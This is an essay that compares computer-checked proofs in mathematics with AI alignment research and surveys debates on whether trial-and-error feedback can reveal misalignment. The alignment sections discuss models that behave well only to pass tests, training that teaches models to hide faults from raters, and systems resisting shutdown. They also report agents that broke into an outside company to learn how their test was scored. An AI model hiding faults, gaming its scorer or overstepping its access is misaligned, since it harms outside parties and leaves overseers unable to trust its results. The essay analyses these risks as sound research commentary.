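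Later work made the proof of the four colour theorem more reliable and somewhat shorter. In the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues reduced the list of arrangements to be checked to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could verify. The method for showing that every map contains a listed arrangement became a standard tool for other colouring problems. But nobody found a short reason why four colours are enough.

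The Kepler conjecture, stated in 1611, says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more of space than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74.05 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined some 250 pages of argument with a very large computer calculation. After years of work, the referees were 99 per cent certain that it was correct. Hales then led a project to check the proof formally, which finished in 2014. Maynard put his confidence in the Riemann proof at "98 or 99 percent" on the day it appeared, before the formal checks were complete.

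A better understanding of ball packing came from a method that did not grow out of Hales's calculation. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the problem in eight dimensions with a short proof, and a week later she and four colleagues solved it in 24. Both proofs use a general upper limit on how densely balls can be packed, which is exactly right in those dimensions. In three dimensions the best known limit of this type is about 78 per cent, which is above the true maximum, so the same argument fails there.

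These examples offer limited guidance about the Riemann proof, because in them people devised the plan and computers worked through the cases. Much of the Riemann code develops standard theories that Mathlib lacked, and ITHome reports that the final argument makes up only 6.6 per cent of the original code. Standard theories are easier to explain than a list of cases. The code also shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, whereas two decades of work cut the list of cases for the four-colour theorem to about a third of its length.

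### How far the proof passes the tests of insight

Tao argued in October 2026 that solving problems is only a means to an end. The Riemann proof has already achieved one important end. Mathematicians can now rely on many of the thousands of published results that assumed the hypothesis, even if nobody ever understands the proof. Whether the proof also contains structural insight depends on what people can learn from it.

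The match between √X theta lifts and √p repeated zeros is a compact idea that makes the exponent ½ less mysterious, but it does not yet shorten the explanation. Someone who knows about the match still can't derive the limit on the sums over primes, where nearly all the difficulty lies.

The proof does better at extending to new cases. Stepanov's idea carried over from polynomials to whole numbers, and the same argument covers the zeta function and every Dirichlet L-function. On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain other number systems. A check the next day confirmed that the code compiles, but the code assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to confirm that it states them correctly.

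A function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936 also provides a good test of whether people know where the method fails. It has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but has zeros off the line, so any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must break down for it at some step, just as a proof of P ≠ NP must break down for 2SAT. This proof probably breaks down at the beginning, because it relies on sums over primes and the function is not a product over primes. A mathematician who understood the proof should be able to say exactly which of the later estimates becomes false.

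## AI alignment, where feedback can mislead

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. Lean could confirm that Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis even though nobody fully understood the proof, but nothing comparable can confirm that an AI system is aligned. Testers can only observe how it behaves in situations they set up. A system that shares its makers' aims and one that behaves well only because good behaviour scores well can get the same test results. The difference might show only after people have put the system in charge of something important, when a mistake could be impossible to undo.

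Everyone in this dispute accepts that trial and error can improve measurable behaviour. They disagree about whether measured behaviour is a good enough guide to what much more capable systems will do. Most of the arguments date from 2021 and 2022, so they can be partly tested against later events.

### Proposals whose flaws are harder to see

Ngo grants that loosely directed exploration often brings measurable improvements in machine learning, but he expects it to work badly for alignment. He argues that the pressures that make a system more generally capable also push it, by default, towards aims its makers did not intend. The reasons for expecting this are very general. For example, almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Without an equally powerful insight into how to avoid this, researchers are unlikely to find a real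 exception and more likely to find a proposal whose flaw they can no longer spot.

Suppose one alignment proposal in 1,000 is sound, and reviewers approve every sound proposal but also 5 per cent of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, they approve the sound one and about 50 flawed ones, so an approved proposal has only about a 2 per cent chance of being sound. Out of 10,000, they approve ten sound proposals and about 500 flawed ones, so the chance is the same. More attempts lead to more reliable results in mathematics because Lean rejects practically every flawed proof, but they help much less in alignment unless reviewing also improves. Researchers who keep revising a proposal until nobody objects may even be selecting for flaws that reviewers miss.

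Ngo does not show that sound proposals are this rare, and his opponents dispute how strong the push towards bad aims is. Either way, it is reasonable for him to ask anyone who proposes an alignment method to say which part is meant to solve the hardest part of the problem. He had spent a long time looking for that part in a plan to make AI systems reveal what they know. The plan seemed to depend on translating the system's concepts into human ones. When he asked Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on the plan, Christiano's main answer was that this step might turn out to be easy.

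Ngo also allows that alignment may be mostly engineering, as Drexler argued in objecting to Ngo's general heuristic. If so, cautious work on existing methods might produce aligned systems capable enough to solve the harder version of the problem.

### Deep and shallow problem solving

Yudkowsky thinks people with this hope underestimate what such a system would need. In September 2021, he and Ngo debated whether AI could make progress on alignment before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky distinguished shallow patterns, which a system memorises in huge numbers, from deep patterns of problem solving, which work in many domains. Humans evolved to chip handaxes and deal with other humans, and they reuse the same reasoning to prove theorems. He argued that, similarly, nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without bringing it close to being able to drive blue ones.

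Ngo thought a system trained mainly to predict things or answer questions might understand the world better than people do and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it. He also argued that evolution did little to make human brains good at science, so it should be easier to build an Einstein-level scientist than a system equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he expected anyone who didn't know what the two abilities have in common to overestimate how far one could advance without the other.

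They came closest to a testable claim when discussing the ABC conjecture. For whole numbers with no common factor where a + b = c, it limits how far c can exceed the product of the different primes that divide a, b and c. Yudkowsky thought a shallow system might prove it by learning proof patterns through self-play, using enormous memory and search to make up for a lack of abstraction. He denied that this would help much with alignment. To solve alignment, a system would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, which he considered even more dangerous than having it design microscopic machines.

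The mathematical results of 2026 give both Ngo and Yudkowsky some support. Language models have helped settle problems at least as famous as the ABC conjecture without first becoming able to take over the world, as Ngo thought possible. Yudkowsky had allowed for a shallow system that could do this, but the word "shallow" doesn't fit proofs that connect distant areas of mathematics very well. However, Claude is a general language model rather than a specialist in number theory, which fits Yudkowsky's view that abilities tend to arrive together. The results are weaker evidence about whether AI can solve alignment, because the most important of them came with proofs that a computer could check.

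Yudkowsky admitted that he had rarely managed to explain what the deep patterns have in common. This makes his theory hard to assess, since he can say that anyone who disagrees doesn't know it. He did offer some evidence from an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had expected AI systems to need separate training for many specific domains, while Yudkowsky had argued that a complex design could work across them. The language model GPT-3 had a simpler design than Yudkowsky had in mind and worked across domains even better than he had argued.

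### Plans that avoid the difficulty

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how about a dozen research programmes deal with a danger he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that at some point a system's abilities will suddenly start to work far outside its training, but its good behaviour will not. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having children, but once human intelligence increased sharply, people invented birth control.

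One plan is to train systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares replies that nobody knows how to keep a system truthful through the turn, or even how to build one that would reliably go on making as much diamond as possible, though diamond is far easier to define than truth.

Another plan, which Ngo had asked Christiano about, is to train a second network to report what the first has learned. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. The scanner might decode vision very well and then be almost useless when one species begins to think about abstract mathematics. He also doubts Drexler's proposal to divide the work among many narrow AI services. He thinks either the services would be too weak to matter or one of them would contain the whole alignment problem.

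Soares warns that he may have misrepresented these plans, since he imagined most of his dialogues with their supporters. He praises John Wentworth's research, which looks for concepts that any intelligent system would share. He expects it to fail, but success would solve a large part of the problem. He predicts "death by problem not assailed" because he thinks hardly anyone is working on alignment, which he considers a problem of normal difficulty.

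Asking how each plan would survive the sharp left turn is a bit like asking why each claimed proof of P ≠ NP doesn't also apply to 2SAT. But 2SAT is known to have a fast algorithm, whereas the sharp left turn is a forecast. If abilities grow gradually, people can retrain the system and update their tools at every stage, and several of these plans look much better.

Soares expects the turn because he thinks much of a system's ability will come from outside gradient descent, the way much of human ability comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. FunSearch is a mild example, since its programs kept improving although its language model's weights never changed. But those improvements were confined to tasks with exact scores, so they support the possibility of such gains without showing that they will be sudden or general. Soares also doesn't expect much more evidence before the turn.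 If he is right, few experiments could count against his view in time.

### Problems that testing hides

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes the usual way of developing technology as trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if this works for alignment, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the ways it could fail. His argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump.

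The simplest way feedback can mislead is by leaving problems hidden. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can do this by making the software fail silently, and then nobody fixes the errors. Wentworth makes the same objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The method also rewards mistakes that the raters overlook, even if the model cannot plan to deceive anyone.

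Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which raters can see 80, and after training they see only 8. If training fixed the other 72, 28 faults remain. If it fixed only 36 and taught the model to hide the other 36, 64 remain. The raters report a 90 per cent improvement in both cases, although the true figures are 72 and 36 per cent. The method can therefore make a model better while making the ratings less informative. How much it hides in practice is an empirical question that Wentworth's argument doesn't settle. People can also look for hidden faults with tests that weren't used in training.

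Such tests require knowing what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator he could build in his garage. The generator works, and he shares the plans online, but he never thinks to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb. An AI could suggest the right question, but that only helps if people can judge its advice. A medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder would not know enough chemistry to decide whether to believe an adviser who says the powder will explode or one who says it lets people see distant places.

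Some feedback also comes too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and laboratory tests did not reveal that it would harm people's minds over decades. Countries eventually banned it, so trial and error worked, but only after enormous damage. Wentworth points out that people survived such mistakes partly because it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century technology.

Wentworth takes his last example from Christiano. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants "can't be done by trial and error", because nobody has a way to score the result. Wentworth considers this the deepest difference between alignment and other engineering, where people usually know what they want. It applies most strongly to attempts to align a system with everything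 people value. An AI that only has to follow a narrow instruction and let people correct it needs to know less about their values, but its makers still have to find out whether it will keep allowing correction.

### What people can learn before a critical failure

Although Wentworth quotes him in support, Christiano is more optimistic about experiments. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time a failure would be irreversible. But he argues that they can learn something from earlier failures. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, measure how far they are from understanding a network's inner workings, and study unsolved theoretical problems.

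Even deception may be open to experiment. Yudkowsky had argued that a system that behaves well to fool its makers would keep them from noticing other problems. Christiano replies that researchers can study such deception in advance and, once they have solved it, can detect and study the other problems. He also doubts that a system could hide great abilities for long, because training constantly rewards impressive results and a system that held back would lose out to others that did not.

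Christiano concedes, however, that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so practical feedback will not force them to solve it in time. Nor will it clearly show which small experiments resemble the real danger. He concludes that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. In his view, this makes alignment much harder for institutions but not much harder as a scientific problem. But choosing the right experiment is part of the science, so the two difficulties are not entirely separate.

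Christiano also claims that checking an idea is much easier than producing it in almost every field, which contradicts Wentworth's story about the medieval lord. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture supports both views to some extent, because Lean could check it but an expert found the text almost unreadable. Nobody has a tool like Lean for checking advice about alignment.

Christiano is more convincing on what failed attempts prove. Researchers at Soares's institute had tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. He regards this as weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because very few people had tried. Computer scientists have since learned how misleading even 25 years of failure can be, from the apparent refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

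*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) objects that Wentworth treats the usefulness of iteration as fixed. What people do before advanced AI arrives can affect whether iteration works. For example, they could develop better ways of looking inside networks, which would make some hidden problems visible. The essay also warns that errors build up in long chains of reasoning without experiments. If each of 20 steps independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 36 per cent chance. This problem affects Soares and Yudkowsky as well as the optimists.

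The later essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in situations like those in its training, and carefully improve it until it accepts correction everywhere. The essay takes this possibility seriously but still expects an attempt to build a corrigible superintelligence to fail. The difficulty is the one Soares raises, that the tests have to stand in for situations nobody has tried yet.

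### A few wrong assumptions

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thinks the problem may look hard because people have misunderstood it. In an online discussion, he called P versus NP a poor analogy for alignment because complexity theorists can build on proofs, whereas alignment researchers rely on many assumptions, any of which could be wrong. He prefers to compare alignment to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens when the galaxy has so many planets.

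Anders Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord argued that the Fermi paradox largely disappears once people account properly for their uncertainty. Suppose there are a billion suitable planets, and the chance that a planet produces a civilisation is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The average chance is about one in 2,000, so the expected number of civilisations is about 500,000. But there is a 50 per cent probability that the chance is one in a trillion, in which case the galaxy is almost certainly empty. People had proposed many explanations for the silence, such as civilisations always destroying themselves, when the mistake was in how they used the estimate.

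Pope suspects that alignment researchers make two similar mistaken assumptions. One is that human values come from a complicated process that depends on the details of human evolution. The other is that training must never produce goals different from the ones it rewards. He argues that human values are themselves such goals, because the brain's simple rewards led people to care about many other things. He therefore thinks researchers should study which rewards produce which values, and use this to train AIs to have values compatible with human ones. Rewarding an AI for helping people may be enough to make it want to help them.

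Another participant objected that this might not carry over to new situations. Humans evolved to like sweetness because it indicated calories, and then invented aspartame, which is very sweet but has hardly any. A powerful AI might likewise find something that satisfies its idea of helping but does people no good. Pope answered that learning tends to produce many values rather than one, so some of them would probably favour real help. But a wide range may also include harmful values, and he called the prospects good but far from certain.

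Pope is right that alignment has nothing like the three theorems that rule out certain kinds of proof for P versus NP. But his comparison doesn't favour trial and error, because finding and dropping a wrong assumption is a structural insight, much as it was when astronomers stopped believing that moving objects naturally come to rest. His argument mainly counts against confidence that the problem is extremely hard, since past effort is a poor guide to how much work will remain once somebody drops the wrong assumption. It would count equally against confidence that alignment is easy if that confidence also rested on a wrong assumption.

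### Automated researchers and agents that study the scorer

By 2026 AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception. Such benchmarks can also measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce a failure, and had to improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities.

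The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had held back, in audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had worked on. They outperformed ideas from experienced human researchers, and starting the agents with human ideas did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need expert guidance for this kind of work.

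This is good evidence for Christiano's view that people can learn from experiments. In the example of the 100 faults, a benchmark that the agents never optimised is a way to tell the faults that training fixed from those it merely hid from the original test. The results on larger models show that the methods carry over to some new cases, which is one test of structural insight, but they don't show why a method works or predict where it will fail. A model 4.7 times as large is also a modest step compared with the change that worries Soares.

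The comparison with human researchers also covers only ideas for reducing failures that people had already identified and learned to measure, as the phrase "well-characterized" in the title indicates. In Wentworth's examples, the hard part is noticing that a problem exists or finding a way to measure it. The finding that human ideas don't help in the search for ways to reduce known failures is similar to what Sutton observed in games, where programs had plentiful feedback. It is weak evidence about whether experts are needed to decide what to measure.

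In another report from August 2026, METR, which tests AI systems, investigated an incident in which AI agents broke into an outside company while being tested. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Programs in mathematical searches had already exploited loose scorers, but people could discard those programs, repair the scorer and start again. In this case, the attempt to get a better score harmed somebody outside the test.

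The incident supports Ngo's point that strong optimisation can work against the people who set the goal. It doesn't establish that the agents had a lasting aim of their own, since wanting to do well in the test is enough to explain what they did. It also supports Christiano to some extent, because people noticed the failure while they could still learn from it. But nobody can tell from the failures people noticed how many they missed. This matters especially for automated alignment research, because an agent that finds out how its work is scored could produce methods that only satisfy the scorer. Researchers therefore need tests that the agent can't reach or predict.

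### Where the feedback is good enough

Feedback on alignment is most useful when people can define a failure, cause it easily and see it soon. To test for sycophancy, they can ask the same factual question with different opinions attached and see whether the answer changes. To test for jailbreaks, they can try many prompts and check whether the model gives instructions it should refuse to give. Testers can measure deception when they know both the truth and what information the model has. Chen and colleagues showed that trial and error can make a lot of progress on such failures, although a low failure rate doesn't prove that every untested prompt would fail to jailbreak the model.

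Feedback is weaker when a system does work that people can't easily check, such as designing a complicated safety method. People can test parts of the work and compare independent reviews, but the reviewers may share a blind spot. Feedback is an even weaker guide to whether good behaviour will survive a large increase in ability. Experiments on successive models can reveal a trend, and a gradual change would give people time to react. If Soares is right about a sudden turn, the trend could look reassuring until the turn came.

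Feedback is poorest on harm that takes decades to appear, on what people should want, and on how a system would act if people could no longer stop it. No safe experiment reproduces that last situation. Researchers can come closer by training a model to hide a fault they chose and asking a separate team to find it. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can score the team's methods. The score is informative about natural faults only if they resemble the planted ones, and judging whether they do requires some understanding of how such faults arise.
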